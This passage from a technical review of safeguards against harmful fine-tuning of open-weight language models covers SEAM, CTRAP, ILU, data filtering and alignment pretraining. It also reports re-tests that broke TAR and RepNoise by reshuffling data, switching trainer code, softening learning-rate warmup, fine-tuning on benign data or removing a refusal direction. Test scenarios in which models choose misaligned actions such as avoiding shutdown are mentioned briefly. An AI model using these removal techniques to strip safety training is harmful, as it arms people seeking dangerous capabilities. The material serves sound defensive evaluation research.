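Self-destruction defenses try to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's usefulness, rather than trying to block it. Yi and colleagues argue that removing specific harmful knowledge can't last, because a capable model quickly relearns it. In their tests, two unlearning methods made harmful data harder to learn at first, but this effect was gone after about 400 steps. Their method, CTRAP, takes the same kind of simulated step as Booster and trains the model to answer every ordinary prompt with one fixed word, such as "error", after that step. After fine-tuning on the 500 harmful examples that had defeated Booster, 11.3% of the model's answers were unsafe, and many of its answers were just the fixed word repeated.

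Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do without a simulated attack. Their method, SEAM, works on the relation between two gradients: $g_a$ for the loss on harmful answers, and $g_b$ for the loss on ordinary, harmless data. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ to lower the harmful loss, the harmless loss $\ell_b$ changes by approximately

$$\ell_b(\theta-\eta g_a)-\ell_b(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b .$$

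When the gradients point in opposite directions, $g_a\cdot g_b$ is negative, and every step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains for this by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}+\beta\,\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attack needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The second term teaches the model to refuse. The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and without it, attacks left the model's general performance intact.

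In one test, Wang and colleagues built the defense with seven categories of harmful content and attacked Llama-2-7B with seven others. General ability is the average score on four standard benchmarks, about 51% before the attack:

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, no defense | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
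| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The trap also worked on new kinds of harmful content, and strong attacks wrecked the model as intended. The gentlest attack, at $2\times10^{-5}$, did best. It succeeded by the standard used elsewhere in the paper, which requires harmfulness above 10% and general ability above 30%. A proxy set of only aggressive runs would have missed this attack.

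SEAM trains the gradients to oppose each other at particular weights, but an attacker can move to other weights or repair the damage with harmless data. The researchers report that SEAM withstood attacks that mixed in such data or added a loss term to preserve ordinary skills. They leave open how well it would withstand attacks designed specifically to get around it.

### Four templates and their models of the attacker

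By 2026 there were enough of these methods to compare their designs. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen and sorted them by strategy. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to stop harmful fine-tuning from working, and three use self-destruction. The fifteen training objectives reduce to four templates. Each contains an alignment loss $A$, which keeps the model safe and useful as released, and something that stands in for the future attacker:

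| Template | Training loss | Model of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}A(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,c(\theta)$ | A change $\delta$ to weights or activations that stays within a fixed bound |
| Information removal | $A(\theta)-\beta\,h(\theta)+\alpha\,P(\theta)$ | Someone who has to build on the harmful features present at release |
| Look-ahead | $A(\theta)+\lambda\,R(\theta')$, with $\theta'$ the weights after a simulated attack | One or more short simulated runs |
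| Coupling trap | $A(\theta)+J(\theta)$ | Someone whose updates keep triggering a link between harmful and ordinary behavior |

In these formulas, $c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks and, as in Booster, $h$ is the loss on harmful answers. $P$ penalizes useful structure in the model's internal states on harmful inputs, and $R$ penalizes whatever the developer does not want to find after the simulated attack. Minimizing $J$ trains the model so that getting better at harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

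Six of the fifteen defenses follow the first template, including Vaccine, and FRPO has the same form with a KL ball as its bound. RepNoise follows the second, pushing those internal states toward random noise. MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP and Antibody are look-ahead methods. SEAM is a coupling trap, and so is a method that trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. The remaining defense combines information removal with look-ahead.

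The boundaries between the templates are not sharp. The paper lists AntiDote, which trains against LoRA changes that a second network generates, under the first template in its tables but discusses it under the third. Methods that share a template can also use different strategies. Booster and CTRAP both take a single simulated step, but $R$ is designed to make the attacked model resist in Booster and collapse in CTRAP.

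Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates protect against only a limited model of the attacker, that nothing enforces the protection after release, and that an attacker who trains for long enough will go beyond what it covers. Their experiments fit this argument, since all 72 attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than it was at release.

The argument explains why protection can run out, but it can't be used to predict when. MLAC trained against simulated attacks of 16 steps and held for 1,000, while TAR trained against 64 steps and mostly held for 500. Booster simulated only one step. It slowed an attack for thousands of steps when the harmful data was mixed with harmless data, but gave no protection against a purely harmful dataset. The length of the simulated attack is a poor guide to how long a real attack the safeguard can survive, so a developer has to measure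 that separately.

Look-ahead is easier to update than the other three templates when someone discovers an attack that works, because the developer can add the attack itself to the simulation, as the TAR researchers did with the two-stage run. With the other templates, the developer has to translate the attack into a larger bound, a new set of features to erase or a different pairing of datasets, and may not know which of these would stop it.

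## When protection learned in one environment carries over to others

Defences such as TAR need many simulated attacks and still protect unevenly against new ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, argue that a single ordinary dataset, even one unrelated to the unlearned knowledge, may be enough to protect unlearning against later fine-tuning on quite different data. If they are right, a proxy set could be very small.

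### Invariant risk minimization

Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), borrows from invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 for models that must work in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a classifier learns to recognize cows in photographs from several farms. A cow's shape predicts the label equally well on every farm, but green grass predicts it better on some farms than on others. Ordinary training pools the photographs and uses both clues. IRM splits the classifier into a part that extracts features and a final layer that turns them into a label. It keeps only features for which the same final layer is best on every farm, which excludes grass because its best weight differs from farm to farm.

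Finding the best final layer for each environment is expensive, so the practical version of IRM replaces that layer with a single number $w$ that multiplies the model's output. It fixes $w$ at 1 and penalizes the model if a small change in $w$ would lower the loss in any environment. ILU treats each fine-tuning dataset as an environment and adds this penalty to an existing unlearning loss $\ell_u$:

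$$\min_\theta\ \ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell_i(w\circ\theta)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the ordinary training loss on dataset $i$, $w\circ\theta$ is the model with its output multiplied by $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. ILU needs much less compute than TAR because it never simulates a fine-tuning run.

### One dataset against three

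In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, using two unlearning methods with and without the ILU penalty. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal states on hazardous text toward random vectors, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as examples of what not to write. The penalty used either GSM8K alone or GSM8K with AGNews (sorting news articles by topic) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

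They then fine-tuned each model separately on six datasets until its accuracy on the new task leveled off. These were the three above and three that no version of ILU had used, which covered the sentiment of film reviews, logical relations between sentences, and paraphrases. The safety metric is the error rate on hazardous biology questions, where 75% would mean pure guessing. The last column averages it over three points during each run and over all six datasets:

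| Unlearning method | Error rate before fine-tuning | Error rate during and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 37% |
| RMU | 68% | 42% |
| RMU and ILU, one dataset | 68% | 65% |
| RMU and ILU, three datasets | 67% | 64% |
| NPO | 52% | 47% |
| NPO and ILU, one dataset | 56% | 56% |
| NPO and ILU, three datasets | 53% | 52% |

Fine-tuning undid most of what RMU had achieved, but the penalty prevented nearly all of that damage. The protected models also learned the new tasks almost as well as the RMU models, with an average accuracy of 82.3% compared with 82.4%.

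Three datasets gave no more protection than one when the total batch size stayed the same. Each of the three supplied 16 examples per step, whereas GSM8K alone had supplied 48. Wang and colleagues suggest that using several datasets makes the optimization harder because unlearning must be compatible with all of them at once.

More surprisingly, the penalty worked about as well when the later training used a different dataset. With RMU and the GSM8K penalty, the error rate was 64% when the later training used GSM8K and averaged 65% over the five held-out datasets. The penalty therefore does not seem to teach the model to resist GSM8K specifically.

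The six datasets may also have been less varied than their topics suggest. With RMU alone, all six runs ended at 41% or 42%. If every run undoes the unlearning in the same way and to the same extent, protection against one should work against all, and the six datasets are close to a single environment.

ILU gave less protection when the later data contained the hazardous material itself. One pass over 60 examples from the unlearned texts reduced the error rate from 68% to 36% with RMU alone, and from 68% to 54% with ILU. Sharpness-aware minimization protected better, with the error rate falling only from 66% to 60%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ILU and TAR both averaged 70% over the six benign datasets, and NPO alone averaged 61%. Training took about two hours with ILU and 124 hours with TAR. But that comparison left out the long hostile training runs that Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR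 to resist. The tests also included no reinforcement learning and no general instruction data such as Alpaca, which is among the kinds of benign data that most weaken refusals.

### More environments than misleading features

The theory of IRM gives little reason to expect one dataset to be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, for linear classifiers, IRM can need more training environments than there are misleading features. With fewer, a classifier can combine misleading features into a clue that looks reliable in every training environment.

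A small example shows how. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and there are $d$ misleading features, all equally noisy. In environment $i$ the features average $y\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers that changes from one environment to the next. A classifier that adds up the features with weights $a$ gets a clue that averages $y\,(a\cdot\mu_i)$. This clue looks reliable if it behaves the same way in all $N$ training environments, for example if

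$$a\cdot\mu_1=a\cdot\mu_2=\dots=a\cdot\mu_N=1 .$$

These $N$ equations in $d$ unknowns usually have a solution when $N\le d$ and none when $N>d$. For example, with two features and two training environments, where $\mu_1=(1,3)$ and $\mu_2=(3,1)$, the weights $a=(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ satisfy both equations, although each feature is three times as strong in one environment as in the other. In a new environment with $\mu=(-2,-2)$, the clue has the wrong sign, since $a\cdot\mu=-1$. A third training environment with $\mu_3=(1,1)$ would have ruled out these weights, because $a\cdot\mu_3$ is only 0.5 instead of the required 1.

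A language model has far more than two features that could mislead it, so by this count a developer would need an enormous proxy set. With a single environment, IRM has nothing to compare, so any feature passes the test. Something else must therefore explain why ILU succeeds with GSM8K alone.

The penalty itself demands very little. If $w$ multiplies the scores $z_v$ that the model gives to each possible next token $v$, and $p_v$ are the resulting probabilities, then the derivative for a correct token $y$ is

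$$\sum_v p_v z_v - z_y .$$

Its average over the dataset is zero when making the model uniformly more or less confident would not lower its loss. Wang and colleagues describe ILU as keeping the model stationary under fine-tuning, but a zero average is only one condition per dataset on a model with seven billion weights. The protected model still learned GSM8K, with 42.0% accuracy compared with 42.4% without the penalty, so its weights could still change. Perhaps any mild constraint from ordinary text makes unlearning more robust. Repeating the experiment with random web text in place of GSM8K would test this and show whether the choice of proxy matters.

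### Leaving the knowledge out

Some safeguards involve no proxy environments and rely on how the model learned the property. The most direct is to keep hazardous material out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered model, they discarded every document that contained two or more terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

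They then fine-tuned the filtered models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, in two runs that updated every weight and two LoRA runs. The filtered models still knew much less than a model trained on unfiltered data. They also trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not focused on biology, and hazardous knowledge did not increase. For comparison, they tested circuit breaking, which trains an ordinary model to scramble its internal states when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working under the same WikiText training.

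The difference arises because circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that the model still has, so any later training that disrupts this suppression can bring it back. A model trained on filtered data has little such knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. Because this argument does not depend on the optimizer, the learning rate or the length of a benign run, it is the best available reason to expect filtering's protection to carry over to untested benign training. It fails to the extent that hazardous material gets through the filter, or that the model can infer the missing facts from permitted ones.

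The case is weaker against hostile training. All the runs used one learning rate and supervised training on raw text, and the attack by Rosati and colleagues suggests that an adversary can speed up relearning just by rescaling weights. A filtered model can also use hazardous information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination of defences they tried. Filtering can therefore offer little protection once the model has a search tool, even if the model's ignorance survives a great deal of later training.

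### Teaching a model how an AI should behave

Filtering works for knowledge, but a tendency to behave well has to come from something in the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents, about 1% of the pretraining data, in which AI systems act well in high-stakes situations. They then measured how often the model picked the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice scenarios. Before any post-training, the documents lowered that rate from 45% to 9%. The researchers had written no documents for a second set of scenarios, drawn from a textbook, but the rate there also fell, from 40% to 6%.

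Much of this advantage survived later training. All the models had the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the extra documents chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues then trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates stayed about the same.

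This last test was long but fairly mild. The multiple-choice questions came from material the models had already seen, and the metric is also multiple-choice. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning, but they did train the models on three narrow harmful datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to behave badly on subjects unrelated to the data. This happened in every model, and none of the pretraining recipes consistently reduced it. A developer who had tested only the programming run would have greatly overestimated how well this safeguard works.

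Reinforcement learning may do better against this kind of harmful data. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction, in synthetic conversations about health, law, business and other fields. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and did the same to a model from before reinforcement learning. Higher scores are better on all five evaluations:

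| Evaluation | Drop without reinforcement learning | Drop after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful data still did most of its intended damage to medical answers, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. This protection is useful because a customer who trained the model on bad medical data would get a bad medical assistant, but probably not a generally malicious one.

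The cause is less clear. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. Elsewhere in the paper, they trained a control model on the same conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness, and it showed none of the broad improvement in alignment. Fine-tuning that control on bad medical advice would have helped settle the question. The persistence test also covered only one harmful dataset, with no benign fine-tuning or further reinforcement learning.

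### Values last and refusals do not

A model can keep one safety property through later training and lose another. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant persona reacts to the text according to a written constitution. They trained models with 3 billion weights with these comments from the start of pretraining, only in its final stage, or not at all. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which concerned safety.

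The researchers tested values by measuring how well a model chose answers that comply with the constitution, and how often it preferred the risky option in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. Models that had seen the comments from the start did best on both. The researchers tested refusals by measuring how often harmful requests and jailbreaks succeeded. Comments in the final stage of pretraining worked at least as well on this measure as comments from the start.

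To test durability, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Values weakened in every model, but the models with comments from the start stayed ahead of the others. The models also became much less likely to refuse direct harmful requests, which succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and 20% to 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. Early comments did not clearly protect against this.

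Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data brought the success rate back to about 2% and restored most of the lost value alignment. This is an easy remedy when the developer runs the later training or can persuade a customer to include the examples, but it doesn't help against someone who wants to remove the refusals.

Two other changes had similar results. Minder and colleagues removed one direction in the models' internal states that earlier research had linked to refusing. Separately, they replaced the special token that marks the assistant's turn with the plain word "assistant". Each change destroyed refusals in all models, but the models with early comments kept their advantage in values.

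The evidence for the lead in values after chemistry training comes from one dataset. The researchers also had to score those models differently, by starting the answer for them, because after that training the models could no longer reply with just a letter. They did not test hostile fine-tuning aimed at the values, and they name reinforcement learning as an open problem.

### Similarity between safety data and later data

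A safeguard seems to last longer when the safety examples differ from the later training data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built chat models from Llama-2 so they could control the safety data. They started with 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers and used a model's internal states to measure how similar each example was to a given fine-tuning dataset. They then trained each model on 1,000 or 5,000 of these examples, choosing the most similar for some models, the least similar for others and a random selection for the rest.

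They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, SAMSum (summaries of chat conversations), 100 explicitly harmful examples, or 100 harmless Alpaca questions that ask for lists. They tested two sizes of Llama-2, and also tested the smaller one with two defences that mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. In 31 of the 32 comparisons, the model with the least similar safety data ended up safer than the one with the most similar. The exception was the smaller model with 5,000 safety examples and no extra defence, after fine-tuning on the harmful examples.

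Dissimilar safety data consistently protects better than similar data, but the effect is modest. In the smaller model with 5,000 safety examples, about 7% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 44.7% were unsafe with similar safety data and 39.7% with dissimilar data. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tunes differing only in their random seed can easily end 5 points apart. The largest gaps between similar and dissimilar data, of 10 to 12 points, appeared in the larger model or when the fine-tuning data included some safety examples.

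Using more safety data helped more. With the full collection of 7,774 examples, the share of unsafe answers after Alpaca training fell to 32.3%. For the model with 5,000 dissimilar examples, mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data, at 3% of the total, reduced unsafe answers from 39.7% to 17.3%.

Hsiung and colleagues think that a safeguard built on a narrow set of examples breaks when later training concentrates on similar examples. A fine-tuning service could therefore keep several versions of a model and give each customer the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's data. A developer who doesn't know the later data can't choose dissimilar examples in advance, because examples unlike one possible dataset may resemble another. The sensible response is to use a wide range of safety examples. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether similarity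 matters in the same way for reinforcement learning.

### A shared mechanism of failure

Topic similarity is a poor guide to whether two training runs will affect a safeguard in the same way. Mathematics problems and film reviews have almost nothing in common, yet training on either one undid RMU to the same degree, and the same penalty protected against both. This is probably because RMU leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model and only blocks access to it, and both runs remove the block.

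Refusals seem to be vulnerable in a similar way. If removing a single direction from a model's internal states disables refusals, then any training that weakens this direction should disable them too, whether the data concern chemistry or everyday instructions. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models can still recognize harmful requests after they stop refusing them. If refusals do depend on this direction, a method that protected it against one kind of benign data might protect it against many.

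The models of Tice and colleagues kept their good behavior through training on hundreds of millions of tokens of programming data, which contain little about how an AI should treat people. The protection failed when they were trained on bad advice, which directly contradicted that behavior. Staying safe through long training on harmless data is therefore poor evidence that a model will stay safe through short training on harmful data.

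When two proxy runs have each broken a safeguard, a developer could test whether they did so through the same mechanism. The developer can restore the component that changed in one model to its original state, then check whether the same repair works in the other. If it does, the two runs probably count as one proxy.

### Distance moved

Methods such as FRPO protect a model within a certain distance of where it started. Distance may predict the damage within one kind of training, but comparisons across datasets suggest that it doesn't do so in general. In the experiments of Hsiung and colleagues, the smaller model with the full safety data gave unsafe answers 32.3% of the time after training on 52,000 Alpaca examples, and 69.7% of the time after training on just 100 list questions from the same collection. The paper does not compare the distances, and more data does not always move a model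 further, but the amount of later training was clearly a poor predictor of the damage.

The direction of the movement probably matters more. Wang and colleagues compared the change in weights that unlearning had made with the change that later fine-tuning made. If $d$ is the length of the later change and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two, then fine-tuning moves the model back along the path of unlearning by

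$$-d\cos\varphi .$$

For a model unlearned with NPO, the cosine was $-0.41$, so fine-tuning moved it back by $0.41d$. With ILU the cosine was $0.09$, so fine-tuning moved the model almost at right angles to the unlearning and, if anything, slightly further in the same direction. A long run in that direction could do less harm than a short one that directly reverses the unlearning. This is one comparison between two models, and an angle computed from billions of weights is a crude summary of what a model has learned. But a developer can calculate it after every proxy run with almost no extra compute.

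### Knowledge, refusals and values

How well protection lasts also seems to depend on the kind of property. Gaps in knowledge have lasted best. Training on WikiText did not fill them, and 10,000 steps of hostile training filled them only partly. Refusals have lasted worst, weakening after training on instruction data, chat summaries and chemistry lessons. Values taught throughout pretraining fall in between. These comparisons mix different models, metrics and kinds of later training, although Minder and colleagues did compare values and refusals in the same models after the same chemistry training.

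Even there, the values and refusals also differed in how the model learned them. The persona's values appeared in about 51 million pretraining documents, while refusals came mainly from some 30,000 safety conversations at the end of training. When the researchers varied the share of safety conversations at that stage from zero to 60%, resistance to jailbreaks changed but values hardly did. The values may have lasted because the model learned them early and from a lot of text. If so, a model that learned refusals that way might also keep refusing.

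Values learned in training can also fade quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (*Alignment midtraining for animals*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 76.8% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a second model, trained on questions and compassionate answers, scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the first model scored 47.9% and the second 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a related experiment, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion but reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not, so the method of later training may matter as much as its length.

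This result conflicts with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added their documents after instruction tuning, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used only about 5 million tokens of documents, compared with about 5.5 billion for Tice and colleagues. When Tice and colleagues instead added only 500 million tokens at the very end of base training, the post-trained model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been there throughout. An early start was therefore not essential in their setting, but 500 million tokens is still about a hundred times what Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. Adding 500 million tokens after instruction tuning would test whether quantity can make up for a late start.

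## Testing a safeguard with a few fine-tuning runs

For most of the safeguards described so far, the developers chose the tests themselves and often ran each test once. When other researchers repeated or extended these tests, the results often changed, sometimes because of a detail that few people would count as a new training environment.

### The same attack, run five times

Qi and colleagues re-tested published defences in 2024. They first attacked the released RepNoise model with its developers' own code, data and settings, changing as little as possible. The original code always presented the attack data in the same order, so every repetition gave the same result. The researchers shuffled the data randomly and ran each attack five times. At two learning rates, $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected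 one.

TAR failed in the same way. The researchers repeated three of its developers' attacks, running each for 1,000 steps with five random data orders. Before an attack, the protected model answered about 25% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, the same as guessing. In the published results, two of the attacks did not raise accuracy and the third raised it to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the unprotected model's accuracy. The published figures lay within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate for the data orders that TAR's developers had tried.

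One run per setting favors the defender because an attacker can try again and keep the best result. If a fraction $p$ of data orders breaks a safeguard, an attacker who tries $k$ random orders succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If each fine-tuning run has probability $p=0.3$ of breaking the safeguard, the safeguard passes a single test 70% of the time, but an attacker with five tries breaks it 83% of the time. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each attack with several seeds and reporting the worst result.

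### A software default that reused the training orders

Tamirisa and colleagues had meant to test TAR on new data orders, but a default in the Hugging Face training software prevented it, as they explain in the revised version of their paper. The component that shuffles data across several processors replaced their random seeds with its own default seed. As a result, the data orders in the test attacks were a subset of those in the simulated attacks, and a test attack could begin with the same text, in the same order, as an attack the model had already learned to resist.

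The mistake is easy to miss because the settings file lists different seeds, so the runs look independent. A developer can catch it by recording which examples appear in the first few batches of every run and checking that the held-out runs start with different ones.

After fixing the error, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that protection at 1,000 steps depended on the data order. At 500 steps, it was consistent across orders in nearly all their attacks. They now report averages over three seeds and claim resistance to hundreds of steps, whereas the first version of the paper claimed up to 5,000. They also found that the retain data, which is meant to preserve harmless abilities, contained a lot of the hazardous material the model was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and trained new models.

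The re-tests of TAR lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't directly refute the narrower claim about 500 steps. But even that claim depends on which attacks a developer includes, and other small changes to the attack also affected the results.

### Trainer code, schedule and data

Qi and colleagues next replaced the custom training code of both defences with Hugging Face's standard program for supervised fine-tuning. They kept the model, data and main settings the same, but the programs differed in small ways, such as which tokens count toward the loss. With the standard program, attacks on RepNoise consistently made the model as harmful as an unprotected one, and attacks on TAR became more reliable. Poor attack code can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, so the researchers recommend widely used, well-tested programs.

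Some attacks on TAR probably failed because the early updates damaged the model too badly for it to recover. In the first few steps, the gradients became extremely large and the attacker's loss shot up. A gentler learning-rate schedule, which raised the rate over 100 steps instead of 30 and then lowered it gradually, removed this spike. With that change, the attack restored most of the hazardous knowledge in run after run.

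TAR had trained the model to have high entropy after a simulated attack, and one way to achieve that is to make the attacker's training unstable. Such a safeguard protects against attackers who leave their training unstable, but competent engineers routinely fix instability. More simulated attacks of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The researchers found it by plotting the loss and gradient size of a failed attack. This takes almost no extra work, and a developer could do it after every proxy run that a safeguard survives.

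Fine-tuning on harmless data can also undo a safeguard. After RepNoise was applied, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions, although RepNoise's developers believed that it removed harmful information. TAR also lost much of its effect when the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the retain data. Since neither dataset should have taught the model anything hazardous, both defences had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Fine-tuning on benign data is therefore a useful test of any claim that a model has forgotten something, because it can reveal the failure without the developer having to guess which harmful data an attacker would use.

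Some safeguards built against fine-tuning also fail without any further training. The first TAR model scored at the level of guessing on the standard version of the hazardous biology test, but above 45% when the researchers presented the same questions in a different prompt template and extracted the choices from the model's full written answers. The second TAR model, trained on the cleaned data, did not show this jump.

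### What a single score can hide

The second TAR model also often produced nonsense when asked 100 harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. Measured with GPT-2, an older language model, the original model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8 and the protected model's answers had a perplexity of 16.4.

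MMLU, the usual test of general ability, had not shown the extent of this damage. The protected model scored 55.0% on it, compared with 65.7% for the original, in line with what its developers had reported. But its score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on a programming test from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied more often with harmful requests outside biology. On one set, its compliance rate rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. A developer who requires $C(\theta)\ge c$ therefore needs a broad measure of capability, and also has to check the safety properties that the safeguard was not meant to change.

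Averages over attacks can mislead in a similar way. The first version of the TAR paper averaged over 28 attacks on the biosecurity safeguard, 20 of which were fine-tuning runs on the same dataset with different settings. Only two attacks used LoRA, and both worked. If those two raised accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 27%, the average would be about 30%. The safeguard would appear to work, even though anyone using LoRA could remove it. Adding more variants of a failed attack would lower the average further without making the model safer.

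### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack's data and settings fixed and varied its length. They applied six defences to four open chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The defences were Booster, CTRAP, Vaccine, a sharpness-aware unlearning method, VAA and SDD. VAA runs a trial attack to find which safety examples the model forgets, then gives those examples more weight. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text.

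Each attack used LoRA to fine-tune a model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, making three passes through the data in 3,375 steps. The researchers tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, which took 72 runs, and did 12 more runs on unprotected models for comparison. They saved 21 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 1,000 new harmful requests and had a second model score the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (fully useful to the person asking). They measured capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

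Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. In most runs it rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the unprotected model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three passes. The six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model ended at 0.528.

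The count of 72 out of 72 makes the defences look more alike than they were, because the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Four runs at the highest learning rate show how different the outcomes could be:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
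| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, the attacked model became harmful and lost some of its ability, but much less than a self-destruction defence is supposed to destroy. With VAA on Qwen3, the final model did little better than guessing on the capability tests. Its harmfulness had peaked at 0.363 earlier in the run, so testing only the final checkpoint would have made the defence look better than it was.

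VAA on Zephyr is the exception to the general pattern. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate. However, the protection substantially reduced capability. The protected model started with a score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the attack was limited to three passes, so a longer one might have broken this defence as well.

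Their experiment has other limits. Each run used one seed, and all the attacks used the same dataset and training objective. The second and third passes repeated the same examples, so the experiment does not show what more varied harmful data would do. The researchers had used the capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences. The early checkpoints were taken while the learning rate was still rising, on a schedule planned for 3,375 steps, so they probably understate what a short attack could achieve. These limits give little reason to think the defences are stronger than they appeared, because an attacker with more seeds and data could only do better.

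### Searching for the strongest attack

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the best settings for each attack. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Two were benign fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one with all the weights. Six used harmful data, for example in other languages or together with jailbreak prompts. The last changed the model's internal states while it was answering, without changing its weights.

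For every pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, which adds up to 7,560 trials. The researchers then kept the trial with the highest harmfulness score among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In symbols, they report

$$\max_{j}\ H\big(T_j(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\big(T_j(\theta)\big)\ge 0.9\,C(\theta),$$

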